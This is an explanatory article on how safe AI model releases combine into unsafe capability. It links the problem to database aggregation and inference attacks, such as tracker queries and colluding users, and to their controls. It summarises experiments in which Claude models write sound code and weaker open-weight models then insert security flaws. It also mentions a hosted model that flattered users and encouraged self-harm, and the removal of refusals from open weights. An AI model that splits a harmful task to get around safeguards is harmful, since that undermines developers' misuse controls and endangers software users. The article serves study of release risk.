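# When individually safe AI model releases combine into an unsafe capability

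## Staged releases, controlled access and the problem of combination

AI developers decide how much of each model other people may use. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine its responses, for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let the public query the model through a website. Before a release, developers commonly test whether the model would help someone do harm, such as write malware or build a biological weapon. They usually test one model at a time, but a user can combine a downloaded model, a hosted service and text from a third system to do one job. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) concludes from experiments that testing models individually is inadequate for this reason. Database designers faced a similar problem decades earlier, when answers that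 were harmless individually revealed a secret once combined.

### What developers release

An artifact here is anything that a developer lets others use, such as a set of weights, an interface to a hosted model, a service for further training or a file of recorded outputs. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks release methods on six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. On a hosted service, the user types a request and reads the reply. An API (application programming interface) lets the customer's own software send the requests, and some APIs also offer fine-tuning, which is further training of the hosted model on the customer's data. Downloadable weights run on the user's own machine, and a fully open system also includes its training data and code.

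| Artifact | Run on own hardware | Inspect | Alter | Copy | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes, given enough memory | Yes | Yes, without limit | Yes | Yes, unmonitored |
| Hosted model (website or API) | No | Outputs only | No | Outputs only | Yes, within the developer's limits |
| Fine-tuning API | No | Outputs only | Within the developer's limits | Outputs only | Yes, within the developer's limits |
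| Output log (stored prompts and responses) | Nothing to run | The text | The text | Yes | No |

A developer can release many artifacts derived from one model, such as several checkpoints (weights saved at different points in its training or version history) or a smaller model distilled from it (trained on its outputs). Each artifact may be open or hosted.

The widest gap in the table is between open weights and everything else. A hosted model can have safeguards that refuse or filter harmful requests, and the developer can tighten them at any time. Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off external filters and train the model to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively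 and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### From withheld weights to selected users

The term "staged release" became familiar through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It came in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). OpenAI published the smallest at once and held back the rest, fearing that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. The next two sizes followed in May and August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write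 more coherent text, so a staged release let OpenAI study the smaller ones in use and apply the findings to the larger. It also gave researchers and the public time to adapt.

The May release included the 355-million-parameter weights and a dataset of outputs from all four GPT-2 models, two of which OpenAI was still withholding. The dataset was meant to help train people and software to recognise machine-written text, and to help researchers look for bias. But from that month on, anyone could work with two sets of weights and text from two stronger models. Those items belonged to a release set, meaning all the artifacts that one actor can use together, whoever released them. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, so there is no sign that this set did harm.

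Models released by other developers can also be part of an unsafe combination. Students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model in August 2019, before OpenAI had released its largest version. The GPT-2 report by Solaiman and colleagues acknowledges that OpenAI was largely unable to learn how far other replication efforts had progressed, and that the impact of one publication decision often depends on the decisions of others.

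In 2019, OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2 under legal agreements, in some cases through a secure interface that let them sample from the model without holding a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops this idea into a general approach in which people use a model through a controlled interface but don't receive its weights. OpenAI's API for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was an early example.

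Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through the model's training, customer vetting, or monitoring and limits on the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building another like it. A user can still copy a hosted model to some extent by training a new model on its answers, and Shevlane suggests query quotas to limit this.

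On this account GPT-2 was a case of selective disclosure, where the developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. Shevlane doubts that this can separate good uses from bad, citing Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The weights were useless without that code, but users could find harmless substitutes for it online and combine them with the weights to get the working chatbot that Microsoft had tried not to release.

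Staging can also fail if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, intending to release the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The word "staged" once meant releasing weaker weights before stronger ones, but its meaning has since broadened. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, applies it to an API followed later by open weights, and to a release that begins with trusted partners and widens to researchers and then the public. Casper and colleagues mention a fine-tuning API as another possible stage before open weights. They add that a developer offering one for this purpose would typically not restrict the training data, because the aim is to see what realistic misuse looks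 like.

For the leading hosted models, release stages now differ mostly in who can use the model and which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a "phased release" that started with a small group of trusted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first restricted its Mythos-class models to a handful of organisations, then released a safeguarded version for general use less than three months later. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that, in the current generation, the public version and the one for vetted organisations are the same underlying model.

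All these forms of staging control how fast access grows, but none of them alone limits what a user can do by combining the new artifact with earlier ones. Any earlier artifacts released as open weights stay in circulation permanently.

### When safe releases combine unsafely

Jones and colleagues formalize the combination problem for models that answer prompts. An adversary has a set of models. At each turn, they look at the exchange so far, pick a model and a prompt, and receive an output. The adversary wins by obtaining an output that meets a stated harmful condition within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this is the ordinary single-model test.

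Fine-tuning services and output logs call for a slightly broader definition. The notation for it is this reference's own. Take a harmful task and an actor of fixed skill and budget, where the budget covers money, computing power and time. Let S be the release set open to that actor. Then C(S) is the best success rate at the task that the actor can reach with S, and C({a}) is the best rate with the single artifact a. T is the danger threshold, the success rate at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The releases combine unsafely when both of these conditions hold:

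C({a}) < T for every artifact a in S

C(S) ≥ T

The composition gain is the difference between the whole set and the best single artifact in it:

composition gain = C(S) − the largest C({a})

It cannot be negative, because an actor with the whole set can always ignore everything but the best item.

In a hypothetical example, an actor succeeds 5% of the time with artifact A alone, 10% with artifact B alone, and 40% with both. The threshold is 30%, so each artifact passes its own test but the pair fails. The composition gain is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. If the actor made one independent attempt with each artifact, at least one would succeed only 14.5% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), so most of the gain must come from the artifacts helping with different parts of the task.

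Now suppose that B alone had given 35%. The pair at 40% is still over the threshold, but B was already dangerous on its own, and a test of B would have caught it. The composition gain is only 5 points, so this is an ordinary failure to screen one artifact.

A trained specialist might succeed 40% of the time with no artifact. Every artifact then scores at least 40% when that specialist uses it, whether or not it helps, so the definition of unsafe combination does not apply. Jones and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by requiring a "bounded" adversary, since someone who can already produce the harmful output could "misuse" any model by having it copy the text. They think this requirement is natural when the misuse has to run automatically on a strategy chosen beforehand, and when the models surpass humans at the task.

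So a value of C(S) means little without a description of the actor. The GPT-2 report sorted possible misusers into low-skilled individuals, moderately skilled programmers and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored teams, and concluded that staged release would mainly affect the first two. Money matters as much as skill. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a component from practical access to it, and estimates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even at reduced precision. A small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Renting hardware narrows the gap, but some actors may still be unable to use a model that anyone can download.

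The definition also differs from marginal risk, the standard that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) proposes for open-weight models. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing technologies already make possible. In the notation above, it is roughly C(S with a added) − C(S), where S is everything already available. A careful assessor who used this measure would catch a dangerous combination at the second release. But the risk assigned to each artifact would depend on the order of release, because marginal risk is relative to what is already available. If the actor in the invented example has no chance of success unaided, releasing B first adds 10 points and A then adds 30, while releasing A first adds 5 points and B then adds 35.

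Resetting the baseline after every release creates a further weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a substantial increase in overall risk. For example, a rule that allowed each release to add at most 5 points would permit a rise of 30 points over six releases with no breach at any step, whereas a fixed threshold on C(S) would not.

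The harder problem in practice is knowing what S contains, since it includes other developers' artifacts and things not yet released. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in its GPT‑5.6 announcement. It wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for the phased release.

Two older ideas help describe how a safe collection becomes an unsafe one. The first is aggregation, where a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. A burglar would learn almost nothing from knowing that a house was dark one evening, but could work out when to come from a record of every evening for a year. The second is inference, where someone deduces a forbidden fact from permitted ones. A hospital switchboard operator who won't discuss a patient's illness may tell a caller that the patient is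 on Ward 6, which is identified on a lobby sign as the oncology ward. Database researchers call this kind of path from permitted facts to a forbidden one an inference channel, and they developed formal theories of both aggregation and inference long before GPT-2.

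## How databases leak through combined answers, and the controls that were tried

Aggregation and inference were both pressing problems for military databases, which hold records at different levels of secrecy and serve people with different clearances. In a multilevel database, every item has a label such as LOW or HIGH, and users see only the items their clearance covers. A user with a LOW clearance can't open a HIGH item, but may be able to deduce it from several LOW ones. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996, *NCSC Technical Report*) wrote the US National Computer Security Center a survey of attempts to prevent this. They note that such a leak can occur without anyone breaking a security mechanism, because it results from the meaning of the data.

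### Sensitive links and sensitive quantities

Ashby and colleagues divide aggregation into two classes. One is data association, in which the link between two items is more sensitive than either item. A firm may not mind sharing its staff list or the salaries it pays, but may want to hide which employee earns which salary. Similarly, the names of companies and government agencies are public, but a company's work for a particular agency may be secret.

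In cardinal aggregation, sensitivity depends on how many items of one kind are collected together. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. The US Army treated its list of units the same way. Telephone and data networks have a similar problem. A saboteur can do little with news of one or two broken circuits, but a list of all current outages may show that the network temporarily depends on a single link.

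Database designers can control data association by storing the link separately. Ashby and colleagues illustrate this with an invented technology company. One table lists its clients, another lists its projects, and a third records which client sponsors which project. Only the third table needs the HIGH label. Users with a LOW clearance can read the first two, but ordinary access control blocks them from the third, so they lack the data to join the two.

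The computer scientist T. Y. Lin extended this approach to larger combinations. Suppose that items A, B, C and so on are harmless individually, but the sets {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H} are dangerous. The owner can break all four sets by withholding only two of the ten items, such as A and F or C and F, and can choose the pair that users will miss least. But somebody has to list the dangerous sets first, and Ashby and colleagues leave that entirely to the owner of the data.

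Cardinal aggregation has no separate link to hide, so someone must decide how many items are too many. The invented company worries that a list of its employees' degrees would reveal which secret technologies it works on. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the dangerous collection is everyone on one project, ten employees or ten per cent of the staff, and find no obvious answer. At a 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby described real army systems in which up to five records were unclassified and more than five were secret (Burns, 1993, *Research Directions in Database Security IV*). Some participants objected that the army was really protecting whatever a reader could infer from the records. If so, naming that secret would work better than counting records. A reader of the troop list could estimate the army's fighting strength from its combat units, but perhaps also from its communications units.

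A sensible limit is still hard to enforce. If more than 300 of 1,000 items would be sensitive, the owner can split the collection into ten blocks of 100 and give each user three blocks. But a user then can't get an item from a fourth block, even for legitimate work. Labelling everything HIGH protects the collection but shuts out most people who need single entries. Capping the number of records per query only slows users down, because they can query again later.

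The most thorough proposal in the survey, by Motro, Marks and Jajodia, counts the distinct records each user has seen on a sensitive subject and releases no more once the count reaches a threshold. It also covers equivalent requests, so if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, requests for either group count toward the same limit. But it handles only simple queries on a single table. Ashby and colleagues concluded that designers could already solve data association, but that effective mechanisms for cardinal aggregation were still a research topic. Some researchers thought cardinal aggregation policies were unsound in principle.

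### Inference channels and outside knowledge

Researchers at SRI International, a California research institute, distinguished three types of inference channel by how firmly the permitted facts support the forbidden conclusion. The examples here are invented and concern a military flight with a secret destination.

- A **deductive channel** exists when LOW data are enough for a formal proof of the HIGH fact. The database might list the flight's cargo as spare parts for one particular base, and also contain a rule that such parts always fly directly to the base that ordered them.
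- An **abductive channel** exists when the proof has a gap that a user can fill with a plausible assumption. The cargo might be winter tents, and a user who assumes that they are for the only unit training in the Arctic can complete the argument.
- A **probabilistic channel** exists when LOW data make the HIGH fact more likely than some acceptable limit. Perhaps nine of the crew's last ten flights went to the same base.

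The wider definitions catch more leaks, but the owner must then decide how much risk to tolerate. At the 1991 workshop, Thomas Garvey of SRI suggested assigning a cost to each assumption and reasoning step used to infer a secret. The owner could leave the channel open if the lowest total cost of reaching the secret was high enough.

Denning and Morgenstern had earlier proposed a measure based on information theory. Let H(y) be a user's uncertainty about a secret y, and Hx(y) the uncertainty that remains after the user sees x. Then:

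INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hx(y)) / H(y)

The result is 0 if x reveals nothing about y and 1 if it reveals y completely. If the flight could be going to any of eight equally likely bases, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A cargo list that rules out six of them leaves 1 bit, so INFER is 2/3. Its inventors saw two serious drawbacks. Hx(y) usually can't be calculated for real data, and the formula ignores how much effort it takes to infer y from x. For example, an encrypted message in principle reveals its contents to anyone who tries every possible key, though doing so may be impractical.

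Many researchers simplified the problem with the closed-world assumption, under which the database contains both the deduced fact and everything the user reasons from. Real users also have common sense and specialist knowledge. The caller in the previous section's hospital example learned half the secret from a sign in the lobby. Ashby and colleagues report that researchers recognised that a general solution to the inference problem is impossible, because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

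Marks found a partial way around this for secrets that are themselves in the database. His method checks whether a set of LOW records implies a set of HIGH ones, without tracing the reasoning between them. He argued that if the method finds no implication, no chain of reasoning can connect the two sets, even one that uses outside knowledge. The method also raises false alarms, because some implications in the data are coincidences.

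Designers usually closed a known channel, where x reveals y, by raising the label on part of x to HIGH. SRI's DISSECT tool looked for two tables connected by both a HIGH path and a LOW one, and could suggest which labels to raise. But an owner can't relabel facts that are already public or that the law requires to be public. Raising a label can also open new channels elsewhere, and it takes data away from people who use them. Su showed that finding the labels that protect certain kinds of dependency with the least loss of data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

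### Subtracting one total from another

Statistical databases have a different purpose. A census office wants to publish facts about groups without revealing anything about an individual, so its database answers questions such as "how many?" and "what is the total?" but never shows a single record. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, demonstrated how little protection this gives. They invented a college with 12 members, five women and seven men:

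| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Seven men | Various | Various | $104,000 in total |

A user who can't see this table knows that Dodd is the college's only female computer science professor and wants to know her salary. The direct way is to ask for the total salary of female computer science professors. An obvious defence is a minimum group size, so suppose the system rejects any question about fewer than two people.

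The user can then ask for the total salary of the whole college, which is $194,000, and the total for everyone except female computer science professors, which is $179,000. Both groups are large, but subtracting the second total from the first gives Dodd's salary, $15,000. To stop this differencing attack, the system must reject very large groups as well as very small ones. With a minimum group size of two, it can answer only questions about 2 to 10 people.

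That rule fails too. The user asks for the total salary of all women ($90,000, five people) and of all women who are not computer science professors ($75,000, four people). Subtraction again gives Dodd's salary, $15,000. The description "women who are not computer science professors" is a tracker, which a user can include in permitted questions to calculate the answer to a forbidden one. It is an individual tracker because it works only for Dodd.

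Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, which works for every record in the database. In this college, "men" is one. The user proceeds as follows:

1. Ask for the total salary of men ($104,000) and of women ($90,000), and add them to get $194,000.
2. Ask for the total salary of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor. The answer is $119,000, for eight people.
3. Ask for the total salary of everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor. This is just the five women again, at $90,000.
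4. Add the answers from steps 2 and 3 and subtract the college total: $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

Dodd is in both of the padded groups and everyone else is in exactly one, so only her salary remains after the subtraction. In general, for a small forbidden group C and a tracker T:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

Here q is any count or sum. If the database has n records and the system answers only questions about groups of k to n − k people, any group of 2k to n − 2k people can be a general tracker. In the college, that means any group of 4 to 8 people.

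Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. No general tracker can exist once k exceeds a quarter of the n people in the database, but a pair of nested groups can serve the same purpose until k exceeds a third. Denning and colleagues used the groups "mathematicians" and "professors" to find Dodd's political donations even when the system answered only questions about 4 to 8 of the 12 people. A limit that strict would ruin the database for most statistical work.

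Trackers are also easy to find. A general tracker must exist if k is no more than a quarter of n and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Varied records are more likely to meet the second condition, and they are the ones researchers want to study. Jan Schlörer, who had discovered the individual tracker, calculated that if all values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups work as general trackers, so a user could probably find one by guessing. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't offer both complete secrecy for individuals and exact statistics about any group a user chooses.

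### Limiting the overlap between questions

All these attacks use groups that share most of their members, so another idea was to limit how far two questions could overlap. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out what that would achieve. In their model, a user may ask for the sum of any k values, but no two questions may have more than r values in common. A user who knows none of the values in advance then needs at least this many questions to discover one:

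1 + (k − 1)/r

To isolate one value from the first sum, the user has to cancel the other k − 1, so each of those must appear in at least one more question. But each further question can include at most r of them.

If each question covers 100 people and any two questions may share only one person, the attack needs at least 100 questions. If the database has fewer than 5,050 records, the attack is impossible however many questions the user asks, because there aren't enough other people to fill the groups. Dobkin and colleagues also constructed an attack that needs 199 questions and 9,901 records, so the rule can fail for a database of that size. Loose rules give almost no protection. If the groups have three people and may share two, four questions are enough.

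Medians can also reveal individual values. If each question asks for the median of a group of k people, where k is odd, and no two people have the same value, a user can find one person's exact value within about 1.5 × (k + 1) + 2 questions. Dobkin and colleagues thought the obscurity of their attacks showed how hard it would be to tell whether a series of simple questions was dangerous.

In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer (1983) dismissed limits on the overlap between queries as having no practical interest. A researcher will often want the average salary of everyone, then of men, then of women, and the first group contains the other two. Under a strict limit, one answer about the whole population would rule out most other questions.

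They were more positive about deciding in advance what to publish. A census office that issues a fixed set of tables can blank out a sensitive cell, then check whether readers could recover it from the row and column totals. If so, it blanks out further cells until they can't. This takes a lot of work, and the pattern soon goes out of date if the data change, but the office can at least examine the whole release together. It can also merge categories, provided that each broader category is made up of whole narrower ones. Publishing counts for both ages 20 to 29 and ages 20 to 30 would reveal the number of 30-year-olds.

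### Auditing, refusals and collusion

Query auditing is a control for databases that answer questions as they arrive and so can't check a complete set of tables beforehand. The database keeps a history of each user's questions and checks every new question against it. Denning and Schlorer describe a system by Chin and Ozsoyoglu that treats each sum as an equation. The system refuses to answer if the new equation, combined with the old ones, would reveal one person's value. After releasing the total for all women in the college, it would refuse to release the total for women other than computer science professors.

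This blocks trackers without banning every overlap, but Chin and Ozsoyoglu's system prevents only exact disclosure, so a user might still learn that a salary lies within a narrow range. Answering a harmless early question can also force the system to refuse a more useful later one. The work of updating the history grows with the square of the number of records, which made the method practical only for small databases.

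The auditing software also has to know what the user knows about the data. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives the example of three answers about four secret values:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If the values can be any real numbers, the equations have many solutions and the answers are safe. Now suppose each value is 0 or 1, for instance because it records whether someone has a disease. The last two equations show that x and y are equal. They can't both be 1, because the first sum would then be at least 2. So both are 0, the other two values are 1, and the user has learned all four.

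Refusing to answer can also reveal a secret. In another of Shmatikov's examples, which he credits to Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the system refuses. The largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, answering would not have revealed the value of any particular number, so the system would have had no reason to refuse. The user can therefore infer that all three numbers are 5.

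Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing in 2005 to close this gap. The auditing software decides whether to answer from the new question and the previous questions and answers, without looking at the data needed to answer the new one. The user has the same information and could have predicted the decision, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example, the system would refuse to give the largest value whatever the three numbers were, because they might all be 5. The method therefore also refuses many questions that would have been safe to answer.

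Auditing one user at a time fails when users collude. One person can ask for the total salary of all women, and a colleague can ask for the total for women who are not computer science professors. Neither has a suspicious history, but together they can subtract one total from the other to get the total for women who are computer science professors. In the scheme where each user may open three of ten blocks, four users can cover all ten. One person with several accounts can do the same. Ashby and colleagues describe a military prototype called LOCK Data Views that recorded which files LOW users had opened, and note that this kind of auditing did not address collusion.

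The owner could pool everyone's history and treat all users as one. This would stop collusion within the database, but users would use up each other's allowances, so an honest researcher might be refused an answer because of what earlier users had asked. The owner also has to decide how long to keep the history, since a patient attacker can wait for old entries to expire.

The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash introduced in 1989, also bases access on what someone has already seen. In their example, a market analyst at a financial firm may start with any client, but after seeing inside information about one company may not advise its competitors. Ashby and colleagues point out that this isn't strictly an aggregation policy, because it applies even if two companies' files are no more sensitive together than apart. It does stop one analyst from combining competitors' files, as long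 as the firm has correctly listed which companies compete. But two analysts who have each seen a different competitor's files can still share what they know, and the policy relies on them not to.

### Noise and reconstruction

Another approach is to add a small random error to each total, so that subtracting one total from another gives an unreliable result. If the system picks a new error each time, a user can repeat a question and average the answers to get close to the true total. The system can prevent this by always giving the same reply to the same question, but then it must also recognise the question when the user rewords it. Denning and Schlorer could see no efficient way to do this if users could combine AND, OR and NOT freely, and suggested allowing only AND. They thought that modest random errors combined with simple limits on queries would give acceptable security for many applications.

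Dinur and Nissim proved that adding noise below a certain size to a database's answers always fails to protect privacy if users can ask enough questions (*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, 2003). In their model, each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user can ask for the sum over any group. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the user can reconstruct nearly the whole database in a practical amount of computing time. For 10,000 people, the square root is 100, so errors of a few units per answer would protect almost nobody.

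The attacker asks about many random groups and then looks for any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the noisy answers. At least one exists, because the true database fits. If a list is wrong about many people, its sum for a random group will usually be off by around the square root of n, which is more than the noise could account for. With enough groups, at least one answer will rule that list out, so any list that fits every answer must be right about nearly everyone. The attacker doesn't need to design clever questions or know anything about individuals beforehand.

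Because of this result, the owner must either add a lot of noise or answer fewer questions. Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the noise needed for privacy makes the answers almost useless unless the number of queries grows more slowly than the database. They were fairly hopeful about limiting the number of queries, because users of a very large database may need relatively few answers.

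### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy turned this trade-off into a rule for adding up losses. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. It compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

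The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns very little about whether that person is in the data or what their record contains. The inequality holds whatever else the observer knows, so it doesn't depend on a closed-world assumption.

For a count, the database can meet this standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is about 14, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 city residents but would make a count of Dodd's 12-person college meaningless.

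Under the basic composition theorem, privacy losses add. If a database gives k answers, each with a loss of at most ε, the total loss is at most kε. One record can change the probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^ε, and these factors multiply, so the factor for two answers is at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). The theorem still holds if the user chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, as users often do in tracker attacks.

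An owner can set a leakage budget, a cap on the total information that answers may disclose, and stop answering queries once it is used up. With a budget of 1, the database could give 100 answers at 0.01 each. Each count would then typically be off by about 141.

The basic theorem assumes the worst about every answer. In practice, some will happen to reveal more than others and the losses will partly cancel out. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove an advanced composition theorem. It accepts a small probability δ (delta) that the guarantee fails, and in return gives this total:

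ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

When ε is small, the first term usually dominates, and it grows with the square root of k. The table compares the two theorems for a δ of 1 in 100,000.

| Loss per answer (ε) | Number of answers (k) | Basic total | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.62 |

The basic bound is better for ten answers, but the advanced bound is far better for 1,000 very noisy ones. Its total of 1.62 means that one record can change a probability by a factor of about 5, while the basic bound's total of 10 would allow a factor of about 22,000. In the middle row, even the advanced bound's total of 5.85 allows a factor of nearly 350, which is weak protection. The theorem makes the privacy budget last longer, but the budget still runs out.

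The owner can now calculate how much more information leaks when users collude. If each account has its own budget, colluding users can use all their budgets on the same person's record. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies this in services that retrieve passages from a shared document collection for a language model. For one common way of adding noise, k colluding accounts leak about √k times as much as one account, so 100 accounts leak about ten times the advertised loss. Experiments with a matching attack confirmed the trend. To limit the total, the owner must either set one budget that all accounts share or assume a maximum number of colluders.

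Differential privacy would not have solved the army's problem with its troop list, because its guarantee doesn't cover a secret that many records support. It hides whether any one unit is on the list, but it is designed to let people learn facts about the whole group, and the army wanted to hide its overall fighting strength.

An attacker can learn more by combining data that several organisations have published about the same people without consulting each other. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) examines this for k-anonymity, a popular way of anonymising records in which the publisher blurs details such as age and postcode until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose a 34-year-old patient has visited two hospitals for the same illness, and a neighbour knows about the visits. In the first hospital's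 release, the four patients who match the neighbour's description have asthma, diabetes, influenza and a fracture. In the second, the four matches have diabetes, a stroke, cancer and an ulcer. Each release alone leaves four possibilities, but only diabetes is on both lists, so the two releases together reveal the patient's diagnosis.

Ganta and colleagues found in experiments that even a simple attack of this kind could breach privacy under k-anonymity and several of its variants. They also proved that differential privacy resists it. If each hospital had published differentially private statistics with a privacy loss of ε, the combined loss for a patient in both datasets would be at most 2ε, even if neither hospital knew about the other's release. Each additional hospital would add another ε, so someone would have to track the total across all of them to keep it under a chosen cap.

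## Dividing one task between several models

An attacker who queries a database can combine its answers to infer a fact. An attacker using several AI models can also divide a task between them. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model with safeguards will do the difficult part and refuse the harmful one. A weaker model that rarely refuses may be able to do the harmful part even if it can't do the difficult one. Jones and colleagues (ICML 2025) measured how much an attacker can accomplish by giving each part to the model suited to it. The attacker doesn't have to defeat the capable model's safeguards, because that model never produces anything harmful. Even a model that refused every harmful request could therefore contribute to misuse.

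In the threat model described earlier, an attacker of limited ability picks a model and a prompt at each turn. The experiments limit that ability mostly through automation. A person chooses one strategy in advance and can't fix individual outputs by hand, so the results don't show what a skilled attacker working interactively could do.

### The vulnerable-code experiment

The main experiment used combinations of models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw, like one an attacker might slip into a public software project. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and three possible vulnerabilities for each, making 300 cases. For each case, a frontier model (one of three versions of Claude 3) wrote sound code, and one of five weaker open-weight models then tried to add the flaw. GPT-4 graded the results, counting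 a program as a success only if it judged that the program would work without changes and contained the flaw.

Jones and colleagues compared each pair of models with two single-model baselines. In the first, one model attempted the whole job from a single prompt. In the second, the same model did both parts in turn, which shows whether any improvement comes from dividing the job or from using two models. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column gives the composition gain with Opus, which scored zero alone.

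| Weak model | Alone (better baseline) | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus | Gain with Opus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 6.0 |

Llama 2 70B is the clearest case. When it did both parts itself, it refused only 3% of the time but succeeded in just 3.3% of cases, so it mainly lacked skill. When it started from working code written by Opus, it succeeded in 42.7%. Mixtral's success rate rose only 6 points with Opus, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference if the two rates are treated as independent. With Haiku, Mixtral did slightly worse than alone. An attacker could have ignored Haiku and used Mixtral alone, so the composition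 gain for that pair is zero.

Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises as either model gets stronger, but the evidence about the frontier model is thin. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models, though usually by less than four points, and Llama 2 70B did almost as well with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. The weak models differed much more, and size explains only some of the differences. Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B version because it refused about 84% of the time, even when it only had to add the flaw. Mistral 7B almost never refused and formed the most successful pair, despite having a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B.

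### Whether the weak models were safe

The individual Llama 2 models were safe on this task in the sense that they almost always failed at it. Mistral 7B and Mixtral were less clearly safe, since they almost never refused and succeeded alone in about a quarter of cases. If the danger threshold were a 20% success rate, testing each model alone would have flagged both as dangerous. At 30%, Mistral 7B would pass the safety test alone but fail it when combined with any of the three Claude models. Mixtral would fail only when combined with Opus, and by a margin smaller than the measurement error.

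How useful a 25% success rate is also depends on what the attacker needs. The rate is the share of cases a model solved, and the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time. An attacker who needed one particular flaw in one particular program therefore couldn't count on getting it by asking again. But Mixtral alone might have been enough for an attacker who could use any flaw in any program, since they could choose from the quarter that worked.

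The grading leaves some doubt about all these figures. GPT-4 judged the programs by reading them. Jones and colleagues thought expert labels for all 12,000 outputs would cost too much, and some of them struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. They argue that grading errors should affect single models and pairs alike. That may not hold, because code drafted by Claude could look more finished than code from Llama, and a grader swayed by appearances would then favour the pairs. Claude also wrote the questions, so they may suit it. Neither bias is likely to account for a jump from 3% to 43%, but the exact rates are less reliable than the finding of a large increase.

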